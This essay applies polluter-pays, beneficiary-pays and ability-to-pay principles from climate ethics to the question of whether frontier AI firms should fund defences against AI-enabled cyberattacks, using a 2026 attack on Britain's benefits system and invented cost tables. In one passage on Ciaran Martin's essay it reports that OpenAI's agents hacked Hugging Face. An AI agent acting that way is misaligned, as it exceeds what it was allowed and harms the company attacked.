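# Polluter-pays, beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles applied to frontier AI firms

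## What AI defence costs are and why climate ethics bears on them

Climate ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with global warming. For about three decades, much of it has addressed who should pay for damage that many parties caused together, some of them growing rich in the process. Philosophers have developed three main answers, called the polluter pays, beneficiary pays and ability to pay principles. Governments now face a similar question about artificial intelligence. AI makes some attacks cheaper to mount, so hospitals, utilities and public offices have to spend more on protection. A few very large companies build the most capable AI, and the three principles lead to different conclusions about whether those companies should pay for that protection.

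Britain had a large attack of this kind in November 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, found a "cyber incident" and took some services offline as a precaution, according to its 27 November notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026). Its portals for the state pension, Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) went down. The 8.4 million people on Universal Credit could not reach their online journals, as Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reported, though about 2.5 million payments a day still went out. The Universal Credit portal came back on 2 December, six days after the attack. Pension and disability services were still offline that day, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*,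 a digest of press coverage.

The government has confirmed little beyond the fact that the attack was deliberate and that AI played some part in it. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the attack indicated AI tools. Later in the same answer he said, "we are confirming that it ..." Downing Street officials were more careful, saying only that the evidence "suggested" AI (Alexander Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, declined to name an attacker, saying that attribution takes time (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). In early December nobody in government had named a model or explained whether the AI had helped human hackers or had run the attack itself. Officials had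 found no evidence that anyone took personal data.

Nobody can yet say whose AI model the attackers used. It could have come from a frontier firm, a company that develops the most capable AI models at very large cost. It could equally have been an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. Burnham could not wait for an answer and ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Whatever the review recommends will cost money, whether or not investigators ever identify the model.

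### Defence costs

The term *defence costs* covers spending that protects people from AI-enabled attacks, whichever model the attacker used. It includes patching software, monitoring networks, stockpiling equipment and medicines, and restoring services after an attack. A patched server keeps out intruders whether they rent a frontier model or have downloaded an open one, so there is no way to divide the cost of the patch between the two.

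Britain's Chancellor announced a package of AI measures on 24 October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) put the total at more than £600 million, including £130 million for AI cyber defence. The biggest item was a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes £100 million of public funding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gave a broader figure of £500 million, which the Budget had added for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review.

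The October package was a preview of the Budget, so adding these sums together would probably count some of the money twice. Nor is all of the £500 million strictly a defence cost, because testing a frontier model finds dangers before the model is released, while protecting a school's network guards against dangers that already exist.

### Mitigation and adaptation

Climate policy marks that difference with the terms *mitigation* and *adaptation*. *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Simon Caney, 2010) takes both from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Mitigation means cutting back the activities that cause the harm, such as by flying and driving less, insulating houses, and protecting the forests that absorb carbon. Adaptation means devoting resources to protecting people from the effects. Caney's examples include sea walls, inoculation against diseases that spread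 in a warmer climate, irrigation in drought-prone places, and subsidies for people who have to leave the coast.

Caney argues that the world needs both mitigation and adaptation. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for decades, so the sea would keep rising even if emissions stopped today, and mitigation alone would leave people on low coasts unprotected. Adaptation alone would be reckless, because continued warming could destabilise the ice sheets.

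The same division applies to AI. A developer mitigates when it limits what attackers can get hold of, by training a model to refuse requests for attack code, guarding the trained parameters against theft, or holding back a release. Defence costs count as adaptation, like the cost of sea walls, because defences affect what happens to victims once attackers have the tools. The reason for needing defences is also close to Caney's. A capable open-weight model stays in circulation once it is published, much as carbon dioxide stays in the air. If every frontier firm stopped work tomorrow, the people who attacked the DWP would still have whatever they used in November.

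The comparison with climate adaptation is loose in two places. First, attackers, unlike rising seas, pick their targets and change tactics when a defence works. Second, the same AI models that find a weakness for an intruder can find it for the system's owner, whereas a coal plant does not protect anyone from rising seas. The second difference matters when deciding what a frontier firm owes, because the firm can argue that its product lowers defence costs as well as raising them.

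Treating defence costs as adaptation affects the choice of principle, as Caney explains for climate. To mitigate a harm, anyone has to know which activities cause it and by how much, whatever they think about who should pay. But a government that wants the richest to pay for adaptation, such as a sea wall, only needs to know how high the wall must be and who is rich. It has to find out who caused how much of the sea's rise if it wants the polluters to pay. Tracing causes is therefore a special burden on polluter pays when the money is for adaptation, and the DWP attack, with no model named, is a clear example. Caney does not think this refutes the principle, because a rule can be hard to apply and still be fair, but advises applying it with caution and not expecting much exactness.

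The three principles, in their shortest form, are these:

- *Polluter pays*: those who caused a harm should bear its cost, in proportion to their contribution.
- *Beneficiary pays*: those who gained from the activity that caused a harm should bear its cost, whether or not they caused it.
- *Ability to pay*: those with the most resources should bear the cost, whoever caused it.

Caney calls polluter pays a backward-looking principle because it assigns costs according to what people did in the past. Beneficiary pays is also backward-looking, since it depends on where people's gains came from. Ability to pay is forward-looking because it depends on who can put the problem right, and in its pure form history is irrelevant. People often blur these principles together in the climate debate, since the countries that burned the most fuel are mostly rich. Caney warns that the match is imperfect even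 there, mainly because of China and India, which both had high total emissions and many poor people. The match could be worse among AI companies. A firm may build a very capable model at a heavy loss, while a company that has never trained a model may make large profits from using one.

### Who is asked to pay now

Taxpayers and the owners of vulnerable systems currently pay most of the cost, and the frontier firms' own proposals would largely keep it that way. In June, Anthropic (2026), the firm that makes the Claude models, published a framework for what governments should do about the most serious risks from AI. Its two parts correspond fairly closely to mitigation and adaptation. The first would require large developers to test their models, publish the results, hire outside evaluators and secure the models. These duties would apply to companies that train models using more than a set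 amount of computing and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The second part, on "societal resilience", amounts to a long list of defence costs. Anthropic wants governments to stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers and to run surveillance systems that can detect an unknown pathogen. It also wants public money for engineers who would help water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals with basic cybersecurity. It wants a reserve of relays and controllers for the electricity grid, and enough funding for the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now. Private companies would bear some of the costs, though not AI developers in particular. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to install patches on a binding schedule, and companies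 that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders.

The framework proposes pooled industry money only for the outside evaluators who would check developers' risk assessments. Anthropic suggests a "common industry fund" so that no evaluator depends on the company it is judging. It does not extend this idea to the larger job of stockpiles, patches and monitoring, for which it proposes no fund or levy, though it does not argue against one. It writes that resilience needs governments, industry and civil society together, and it offers its list of measures as priorities rather than finished policy. Its reason for building resilience is that attacks must become harder "wherever the capability originates", and a company could easily use that as a reason not to pay alone.

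On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted AI labs to supply their best models to defenders and governments to help coordinate and fund the work. In the letter itself, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories call on governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or budget. They also call on frontier AI companies to provide "significant funding", along with model access, training and hands-on support.

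The letter is not a pledge, since it contains no sum or deadline and commits no signatory to anything. The frontier firms that signed it endorsed the view that frontier firms should contribute a significant amount. That will be awkward for any of them that later denies owing anything, but a treasury could not budget for it. At least one offer on record is more definite. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million between them in resources for a new British biosecurity lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That wording sets a maximum but no minimum, and the resources need not be cash.

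In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Ciaran Martin (2026), the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that frontier firms push their products forward in ways that cause serious problems, then write letters calling on other people to clear up the consequences. Martin accepts that many of the firms' leaders are acting in good faith and credits them with releasing their strongest models carefully. The complaint resembles the polluter-pays principle, but instead of a levy, Martin wants the next letter to set out how the law could hold someone accountable for what AI agents (systems that act on their own) do in cyberspace. Martin was writing after OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a case like that, everyone knows whose system did the damage, and ordinary legal liability might be enough. Defence costs are harder to assign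 because a hospital has to buy protection before any attack has happened, without knowing whose model will be behind it.

Martin's essay also contains a point in the firms' favour. In September, Martin judged the evidence that malicious hackers had used AI to damaging effect "incredibly thin". The evidence has changed since then, though it is hard to say by how much. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), but this figure does not measure harm. The centre also stressed, as Alexander Martin reported, that these attacks were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to get the basics right. The government had already admitted in January that its approach to cyber security had failed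 for years. Some of the cost that now seems due to AI is for overdue security work that ordinary criminals would have made necessary sooner or later.

### A worked case

No real figures exist for how much of the threat each party causes, so an invented example is useful. Suppose a state spends $10 billion a year on a defence programme. Without AI, 40% of the threat would still exist, from ordinary criminals, hostile states and natural disease. Four AI developers account for the other 60%. A fifth company, a retailer, uses AI in its business but adds nothing to the threat.

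| Party | Share of the threat | Yearly gain from AI | Yearly surplus from all business |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, frontier firm | 15% | $20bn | $30bn |
| B, frontier firm | 15% | $5bn loss | nil |
| C, small domestic open-weight developer | 10% | $1bn | $1bn |
| D, foreign developer | 20% | $4bn | $4bn |
| E, retailer that only uses AI | none | $10bn | $20bn |
| No AI involved | 40% | – | – |

The numbers are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic easy. The programme is many times larger than the British sums above. The state can bill A, B, C and E, but D is out of its reach. The case assumes that the cost of defence divides in the same proportions as the threat. This favours the polluter-pays principle, because in reality one patch keeps out every attacker.

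Each principle uses one column: polluter pays uses the share of the threat, beneficiary pays uses the gains from AI, and ability to pay uses the surplus, which is what a company has left over from everything it does. A ranks high on all three. B has contributed as much to the threat as A and has lost money doing so. C is within the state's reach but has little surplus, and it can no longer withdraw its model. D has contributed the most to the threat. E has contributed nothing to the threat, but it gains more from AI than B, C and D combined and has the second-largest surplus.

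## What the polluter pays principle says and what would count as AI pollution

The name "polluter pays" covers two different principles. The economic principle holds that a polluter should bear the costs of its pollution so that it has a reason to pollute less. The moral principle holds that whoever does harm should put it right. People rarely separate the two because they usually apply to the same party, but one could justify charging an AI firm where the other does not.

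### The economic principle

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first international version of the polluter pays principle in 1972. It said that polluters should pay for the measures public authorities chose to keep the environment "in an acceptable state". The OECD was partly worried about trade. If one government bought filters for its steelworks and a neighbouring government did not, the first country's steel would be cheaper only because taxpayers had covered part of its cost. The 1972 text was therefore mainly a rule against subsidies. The OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) points out that a steelworks could comply by fitting its own filters, without paying anybody.

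Later versions cover more than the cost of preventing pollution. Under Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations summit in 1992, the polluter should in principle "bear the cost of pollution". The European Union's treaties make the principle one of the foundations of its environmental policy. The OECD calls the 1972 version the principle "in a strict sense", and uses "in a broad sense" for versions that add taxes, clean-up and compensation. The European Commission's *Fitness Check of the Polluter Pays Principle (PPP)* (2026) uses the broad sense. The reasoning behind the principle concerns *externalities*, which are costs or benefits that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. If a factory's prices leave out the illness that its smoke causes, customers buy too much from it and the factory has little reason to clean up. Making the factory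 pay brings the cost of that illness into its prices.

What a frontier AI firm owes depends on whether a government adopts the strict or the broad version of the principle. The strict version covers prevention and control, which correspond to mitigation in AI. A firm that pays for its own safeguards has met it and owes nothing towards defence costs such as a hospital's network monitoring. Only the broad version covers those costs. Britain's Budget set aside public money for testing frontier AI, and because testing is prevention, on a strict reading the state is subsidising the developers. A government could defend the spending under the OECD's rules, which allow some aid for new pollution-control technology.

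However, no legal text cited here classifies AI as a pollutant. The European Commission defines pollution as substances, vibrations, heat, noise or odour that enter air, water or land, along with harmful overuse of natural resources, and a language model is none of these. The closest analogy in EU law may be invasive species, to which some legislation also applies the principle. An open-weight model resembles a plant that has escaped from a garden, because nobody can recall either. The economic reasoning behind the principle requires only an externality, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists cybersecurity among AI's externalities. A government that accepted this reasoning could pass a new law for AI rather than claim that existing laws already apply.

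### The moral principle

Daniel Butt's *'The Polluter Pays'* illustrates the moral principle with a broken window. The owner of the house expects whoever broke the window to pay for it, rather than the villager best able to afford a new pane, and this expectation makes sense without a theory of prices.

Henry Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) starts from the rule, which parents everywhere teach, that children should clean up their own mess. People who leave their mess to others gain at the others' expense. So when a party has taken an unfair advantage by imposing costs on people without their consent, those people may demand that it carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the advantage it took, to restore equality between them. Shue regards the economic polluter pays principle as "considerably weaker", because it only puts future pollution costs into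 future prices.

*In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Neumayer, 2000) applies the same idea to countries, arguing that those that caused the damage have to compensate for it as a matter of accountability rather than blame. Whether an AI firm should have to pay only if it knew of the danger or was at fault is a separate dispute.

### Where the two principles part

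Suppose a company published a capable open-weight model in 2025, then shut its AI division. Attackers still use the model, and a government spends $100 million a year on defences against it. The economic principle gives little reason to charge the company now, because the model cannot be withdrawn and the company will not publish another. A retrospective charge might deter other developers, but a government can deter them just as well by announcing a charge on future releases. Under the moral principle, the company owes something because other people are still paying to deal with a problem it created.

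European environmental law follows the economic principle here. The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) makes businesses liable for environmental damage but excludes damage from before its implementation deadline.

The economic and moral principles can also diverge when there is an economic case for charging someone who did not cause the pollution. In 1975 the European Commission recommended placing the cost at whichever point offers the best solution administratively and economically. According to the OECD, governments then choose the polluter for reasons of efficiency or convenience "and not of equity", and a manufacturer may count as the polluter when its customers throw its product away. A handful of large AI firms with known addresses and audited accounts would be very convenient to bill, which is a respectable reason to charge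 them under the economic principle but not under the moral one.

The two also differ on where the money has to go. A tax corrects a product's price even if the treasury spends the proceeds on roads, but a debt to the people who paid for the defences remains unpaid until the money reaches them.

### The argument against frontier firms

The case for charging frontier firms under the moral principle has two premises:

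1. Those who contribute to a harm should pay for it, in proportion to their contribution.
2. Releasing a capable AI model raises other people's defence costs.
3. So a developer that releases a capable model should pay a share of those costs, in proportion to what its release added.

*Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, a survey of the climate debate, states the first premise in almost the same words and reports that climate ethicists widely regard the polluter pays principle as the most intuitive of the three main principles. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, distinguishes two readings of it. On the "micro" reading, a polluter pays for the damage that its own act caused. On the "macro" reading, polluters as a group pay for the damage they cause as a group, each in proportion to its contribution. Caney argues that only the macro reading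 can work for climate, since nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory's emissions. AI defence costs also require the macro reading, because one defence guards against every model at once and its cost can't be traced to any one of them.

Courts and legislators have been wary of the macro reading. The European Union's directive imposes liability for diffuse pollution only where a causal link can be established between the damage and individual operators. Under that test, an AI developer would escape almost every claim for defence costs. A tax or levy would therefore suit the macro reading better than a lawsuit, though this does not make the reading unfair.

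Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, raises a related difficulty. Holding someone responsible for an outcome normally requires an identifiable harm, an identifiable victim and a way to trace the harm to a particular agent. A raised risk is not enough. Defence costs meet the first two conditions but not the third. A hospital that spends $300,000 on monitoring has lost that money even if no attacker ever comes, but the loss can't be traced to a particular agent.

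AI also avoids a problem that takes up much of the climate debate, which is whether descendants should pay for the emissions of polluters who have died. Nearly all the companies that released today's capable models still exist, often under the same managers.

A more serious gap concerns entitlements. Caney points out that the principle is incomplete without an account of how much each party was allowed to emit. Neumayer supplies one for carbon, by giving every person an equal share of the atmosphere. A country's debt is then:

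*Historical emission debt = the sum, over all years, of (the country's emissions − its share of world population × world emissions)*

A country's debt counts only gas that is still in the air. A country with 5% of the world's people and 15% of one year's emissions adds 10% of that year's total to its debt, less whatever has since decayed. Countries that emitted less than their population's share have a negative debt, and the debts of all countries add up to zero.

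Nobody has proposed a comparable quota for dangerous capability, and it is hard to see what an equal share would be. Nobody has a right to arm criminals, which is a reason to set the quota at zero, but a zero quota would also charge the makers of search engines, network scanners and programming languages, since attackers use those too. A more workable baseline is the level of threat that would exist without AI, so that developers owe only for the increase. The worked case uses that baseline when it sets aside 40% of the threat. The choice of baseline is a judgment about fairness and does not follow from the facts about who caused what.

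### What the emission would be

The second premise refers to "releasing" a model, but a developer does several things that might count as the polluting act.

Training is the easiest stage to measure because it uses large amounts of computing. But nothing from a model kept in the laboratory reaches outsiders unless somebody steals it. A charge on training would also fall equally on a model that designs drugs and one that writes code for cyberattacks.

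A government could instead measure how much access a firm sells, using its revenue or the volume of text its models process. These figures already exist and rise with use. But nearly all of that use is harmless, and a small developer that gives its model away would owe nothing even if attackers used it heavily.

Of the things that could count as AI pollution, misuse is closest to the harm. But most misuse stays hidden. No model has yet been named in the attack on Britain's benefits system, for example. Each misuse is also a crime that someone other than the developer chose to commit, which may or may not excuse the developer. Misuse is also a poor basis for charging developers for defence costs, because a hospital has already paid for its protection by the time any misuse happens.

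The remaining option is release, the point at which people outside the company can use the capability. Release fits defence costs best because it is what defenders react to. It still needs weighting, because a firm that sells supervised access can cut off a suspicious customer or withdraw the model, while a developer that publishes the parameters can do neither. Faivre and Cen stress that the choice of what to tax affects behaviour as well as fairness, since firms cut back on whatever a government taxes. If it taxes training, firms train less. A charge on release that falls as the model becomes harder for attackers to use would give firms a reason to improve their safeguards, provided that somebody can measure that difficulty.

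### Capabilities compared with carbon

The word "proportion" in the first premise is easy to apply to carbon dioxide. *Distributing the burdens of climate change* (Page, 2008) notes that a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and that scientists have good, if imperfect, methods for measuring how much each country emits. Dividing a country's emissions by the world's therefore gives a fair first estimate of its share.

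AI capability has no unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of pollutant. Testers can score models on hacking tasks, but a model with twice the score does not do twice the damage. Two models with the same score also pose different risks if one refuses most criminal requests and the other refuses none.

The larger problem is that capabilities do not add up. Take firms A and B from the worked case, leave C and D out of it, and suppose that their models are equally good. With neither model in the world, defence costs $4 billion a year. With either one alone it costs $6.5 billion, and with both it costs $7 billion, because attackers who already have one good model gain little from another. Together the two firms add $3 billion. There are at least three ways to divide that sum:

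| Way of counting | A owes | B owes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state would save if only that model vanished | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $1bn |
| What each model added when it came out (A first) | $2.5bn | $0.5bn | $3bn |
| The average over both possible orders | $1.5bn | $1.5bn | $3bn |

The first way of counting leaves most of the cost uncharged, because any one firm's withdrawal would change very little. The second charges the first firm for nearly everything and rewards a rival for arriving three months later. The averaging method, which game theorists call the Shapley value, charges the same amount for equal models and covers the whole cost. It is probably the fairest of the three, and it matches the equal 15% shares in the worked case, but it requires estimating what defence would have cost in scenarios that never happened.

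A second model can also add a great deal to the harm. For example, firm A's model may be good at finding flaws and firm B's at turning them into working attacks, with neither much use to a criminal without the other. Removing either model would then prevent the full $3 billion in losses. If each firm paid for the losses that removing its model would prevent, the state would collect $6 billion for $3 billion in losses.

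Carbon is the harder case in one respect, because an AI capability becomes much less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can find. A model that caused alarm two years ago may add little to this year's costs, even if attackers can still download it. Shares of the threat would therefore need regular revision, and old releases would gradually stop counting toward what firms owe.

The charge also has to take into account the protection that AI gives defenders. If A's model adds $1.5 billion to defence costs and saves defenders $600 million, A will say that it owes $900 million. Rich countries make a similar argument about climate, that their industry also gave the world medicines and machines. Shue answers that poor countries mostly paid for those benefits, so the benefits don't reduce what rich countries owe for the damage. The same answer applies to A where defenders bought its model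 at the normal price, but A deserves credit where it gave hospitals free access. Neumayer would allow a slight discount for benefits that spread to everybody. For AI, these might include a firm's work finding and reporting flaws in software that the whole world uses.

### Flawed software and unpatched machines

The second premise is weakest in an ordinary kind of attack. A software maker writes a program with a flaw, a hospital that runs the program delays installing the patch, and a criminal uses an AI model to find the hospital's machine and break in. If the flaw, the delay or the model were absent, the break-in probably would not happen. The British authorities said that the November attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness, so such cases may be common.

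The economist Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), argued that harm of this sort is reciprocal. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery had run for many years without troubling the doctor next door, until the doctor built a consulting room against the shared wall and complained about the noise. The machinery harmed the doctor, but silencing it would harm the confectioner, and the conflict would not have arisen without both of them. Coase thought the useful question was which arrangement avoids the greater loss. If the neighbours could bargain at no cost, they would find that arrangement themselves, whichever of them the law favoured. The OECD accepts that under some conditions the most efficient solution is for the victim to pay the polluter.

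Thousands of hospitals and councils cannot realistically bargain with AI developers, so the legal rule matters. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a rule that puts the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest expense.

In an invented example, a thousand hospitals use the same program, which has a security flaw. Its maker could have found the flaw before the sale by spending $1 million on checks. Once the program is in use, writing a patch costs $1 million and installing it costs each hospital $5,000, for a total of $6 million. An AI developer could disable its model's ability to find such flaws, but it would lose $200 million in sales, and attackers could switch to another model. The software maker is therefore the cheapest cost avoider before the sale, and the hospitals are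 once the patch exists.

The answer changes when a new model can find thousands of flaws in a week, faster than anyone can repair them. Suppose the resulting emergency work costs the country an extra $500 million. The developer could avoid most of that by giving software makers early access and delaying general release for two months, at a cost of $50 million. The developer is now the cheapest cost avoider, so on Calabresi's test it should bear the cost of the emergency work, while the makers and operators still bear the cost of ordinary flaws and neglect.

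Much of the overdue work fits the same pattern. Suppose a ministry would have done $100 million of security repairs in four years' time, but AI forces it to do them now. The developers caused only the cost of spending that money four years early, which is about $18 million at 5% interest.

Coase's point has less force under the moral principle than it first appears to. The doctor and the confectioner interfered with each other, but a hospital with an old server imposes nothing on an AI firm. The hospital's neglect reduces the amount the firm added to the cost but does not eliminate it. Software makers are more plausible polluters, because some of them saved money by checking their products less and left customers to deal with the consequences. Coase does show that identifying the polluter from a list of causes requires some view of what each party was entitled to do, and Caney reaches the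 same conclusion. The European Union lets its member states set their own rules for dividing costs among several causes and treat a product's users differently from its producers.

Paying for defence could also make defenders careless. If developers covered the damage from AI-enabled attacks, hospitals would have less reason to install patches. If developers refunded whatever hospitals spent on security, hospitals would buy too much and claim old repairs as AI defence costs. Taxing the polluter and giving the victims nothing would avoid both problems, but the victims would not get the compensation they are morally owed. A better compromise is a fixed grant for each hospital, based on its size and the cost of a standard set of defences, and paid only if it keeps up with known patches. Because the grant is fixed, a hospital that wastes it bears the loss itself.

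### The strict bill

Page distinguishes strict liability, under which whoever causes a problem must pay, from a conditional form that also requires something else, such as knowledge of the harm. The strict form gives the simplest bill for the $10 billion programme in the worked case, with each developer paying its share of the threat multiplied by the cost. The last column shows how the bill changes if software makers and system operators take responsibility for half of the AI-enabled threat, a fraction chosen only for illustration.

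| Party | Share of the threat | Strict bill | Bill if makers and operators carry half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, frontier firm | 15% | $1.5bn | $0.75bn |
| B, frontier firm | 15% | $1.5bn | $0.75bn |
| C, small domestic open-weight developer | 10% | $1bn | $0.5bn |
| D, foreign developer | 20% | $2bn | $1bn |
| E, retailer that only uses AI | none | nil | nil |
| Software makers and operators | – | nil | $3bn |
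| No AI cause | 40% | $4bn that no developer owes | $4bn that no developer owes |

The two frontier firms, A and B, each owe $1.5 billion, which together makes up 30% of the programme. A can pay its share out of a $30 billion surplus, but B has no surplus. C's bill would take its entire annual surplus, and the state cannot collect the $2 billion that D owes.

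## Charging the maker for what users do: the parallel with fossil-fuel companies

The strict bill charges developers for attacks that other people carry out. This makes an AI firm more like an oil company that sells petrol than a driver whose car produces the fumes. Most of the climate debate has been about countries, but some researchers argue that the companies that extract and sell fossil fuels should pay too, and two American states have put that idea into law.

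### The case against carbon producers

The argument depends on knowing how much carbon each company has sold. Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, identified 90 large producers of coal, oil, gas and cement, including both companies and states. He collected their production records, the oldest from 1854, and multiplied each year's output by the carbon content of the fuel. He left out oil that customers never burn, such as oil used in lubricants or road surfaces, and added the gas that producers burn off or leak. If one company had bought another, he assigned the acquired company's past emissions to the buyer.

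The total came to 914 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 63% of the world's industrial emissions of carbon dioxide and methane from 1751 to 2010. About 89% came from burning the fuel the producers had sold, so most of the total was in a sense other people's pollution. Heede presented the figures as facts and invited readers to consider what followed from them. One reason for looking at producers was that they had received much of the wealth from fossil fuels, including producers in countries that burned little fuel themselves.

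*Responsible for what?* (Shue, 2017) makes the moral argument. Shue accepts that finding fuel and selling it to people who want it is generally not wrong, and that causing harm does not by itself make anyone morally responsible. If C trips B on an escalator and B falls into A, B has helped cause A's fall but C deserves all the blame. A contribution is blameworthy only if it breaks an accepted principle, which in this case is "do no harm". A company that learns its product is seriously harmful must make it safer or replace it with something harmless as fast as it can. Society's need for energy excuses the harm for a while, but only if the company works hard to end it. If it doesn't, it also has a duty to clean up its own mess, which includes helping to pay for adaptation.

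An AI firm could use much of this in its own defence. Safeguards make the product safer, so a firm that works hard on them might say it has kept to the principle and owes nothing more. But the excuse of necessity is weaker for AI than for oil. Twentieth-century economies could not have stopped using fuel overnight, but it is much less clear that anyone needs a more capable model this year rather than next.

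The case against the oil companies also relies on how they behaved. Grasso and Heede (2023), in *Time to pay the piper*, accuse them of spreading disinformation about climate science and lobbying to delay action. That charge is harder to make against frontier firms, several of which have signed public warnings about AI-enabled attacks.

### Putting a price on the producers' share

Grasso and Heede calculate what 21 of the largest fossil-fuel producers should pay between 2025 and 2050. Using a survey of 738 economists, they estimate that climate damage over those years will cost $99 trillion, and they attribute $70 trillion of it to fossil fuels. They divide the $70 trillion equally among the companies that produce the fuel, the people and businesses that burn it, and the political authorities that should have restrained both. The producers' third is $23.2 trillion. Each company owes the same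 percentage of that sum as it contributed to the world's fossil-fuel emissions since 1988, the year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change began work.

The last step adjusts for need. Companies in richer countries pay in full, state companies in less wealthy countries pay half, and state companies in poorer countries pay nothing.

| Company | Share of emissions, 1988–2022 | Adjustment | Bill, 2025–2050 |
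|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 4.78% | pays in full | $1,110bn |
| ExxonMobil | 2.06% | pays in full | $478bn |
| Gazprom | 4.49% | pays half | $522bn |
| National Iranian Oil | 2.60% | exempt | nil |

ExxonMobil would pay an average of about $18.4 billion a year, less than the $19.7 billion profit it made in the third quarter of 2022. The 21 companies together would owe $5.4 trillion.

The weakest step is the division into thirds. Grasso and Heede admit that there is no objective way to weigh the three groups, and say they chose equal shares for simplicity. In the worked case, the four developers' strict bills total $6 billion. If developers were responsible for only a third of the AI-enabled threat, they would owe $2 billion together, and firm A's bill would drop from $1.5 billion to $0.5 billion. Attackers and governments would owe $2 billion each. The state can bill a motorist or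 a power station, but it can't bill an unknown hacker, so in practice the public would pay the attackers' third. Taxpayers would also pay the governments' third and the $4 billion that has no AI cause, bringing their share to $8 billion of the $10 billion programme.

*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, by Callahan and Mankin (2025), takes a different approach, asking how much richer the world would be if one company had never emitted anything. The calculation has three steps:

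1. A simple climate model simulates the world's temperature with and without the company's emissions, including those from the fuel it sold.
2. Results from larger climate models translate the difference into local changes in the five hottest days of the year.
3. An economic model, fitted to past data, estimates how much income each region lost because those days were hotter.

Callahan and Mankin ran the comparison thousands of times to allow for uncertainty at each step. They estimate that extreme heat caused by 111 producers cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a very likely range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share was between $0.79 trillion and $3.6 trillion. These figures exclude other damage, such as that from floods and rising seas. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* links 213 heatwaves to 180 producers, whose emissions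 account for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since the late nineteenth century.

The results also depend on when the counting starts. A company with 5% of the world's emissions would be responsible for $4.2 trillion of losses from heat if its emissions were counted from 1850, $3.3 trillion if they were counted from 1977, when ExxonMobil first successfully projected warming, and $2.5 trillion if they were counted from 1990. As Callahan and Mankin point out, the start date can't be determined scientifically, so courts and legislators would have to choose it.

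Removing one producer at a time works for carbon because the losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, by about $834 billion for each percentage point. It would work badly for AI, where removing one model changes very little if a rival's is just as good. AI also has no equivalent of the first step, since nobody has a method for predicting next year's attacks from this year's releases.

### The Vermont and New York laws

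Lawsuits against fossil-fuel companies had produced little money by the spring of 2025. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reports that only a small fraction of climate cases worldwide had succeeded, and none of those had ended in liability damages. Vermont and New York instead passed "climate superfund" laws in 2024, named after an older federal programme that makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste.

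Vermont's law applies to companies that have put more than about a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas into the air over a long period, counting the fuel they sold. The state estimates what climate change has cost it and charges each company in proportion to its emissions, whether or not the company was careless. In simplified form:

*Company's bill = the state's climate costs × the company's share of the emissions counted*

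The law charges fossil-fuel producers for adaptation, since the money would go to projects that repair damage or prepare for more of it. This is the closest existing parallel to billing AI firms for defence costs.

New York fixed in advance the total its law was meant to raise, $75 billion over 25 years, or about $3 billion a year. The money was to come from domestic and foreign companies that extract or refine fossil fuels, for emissions between 2000 and 2024 (Jones (2026), in *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*). If the state divided the total in proportion to emissions, a company with 2% of the emissions counted would owe $1.5 billion, or $60 million a year for 25 years.

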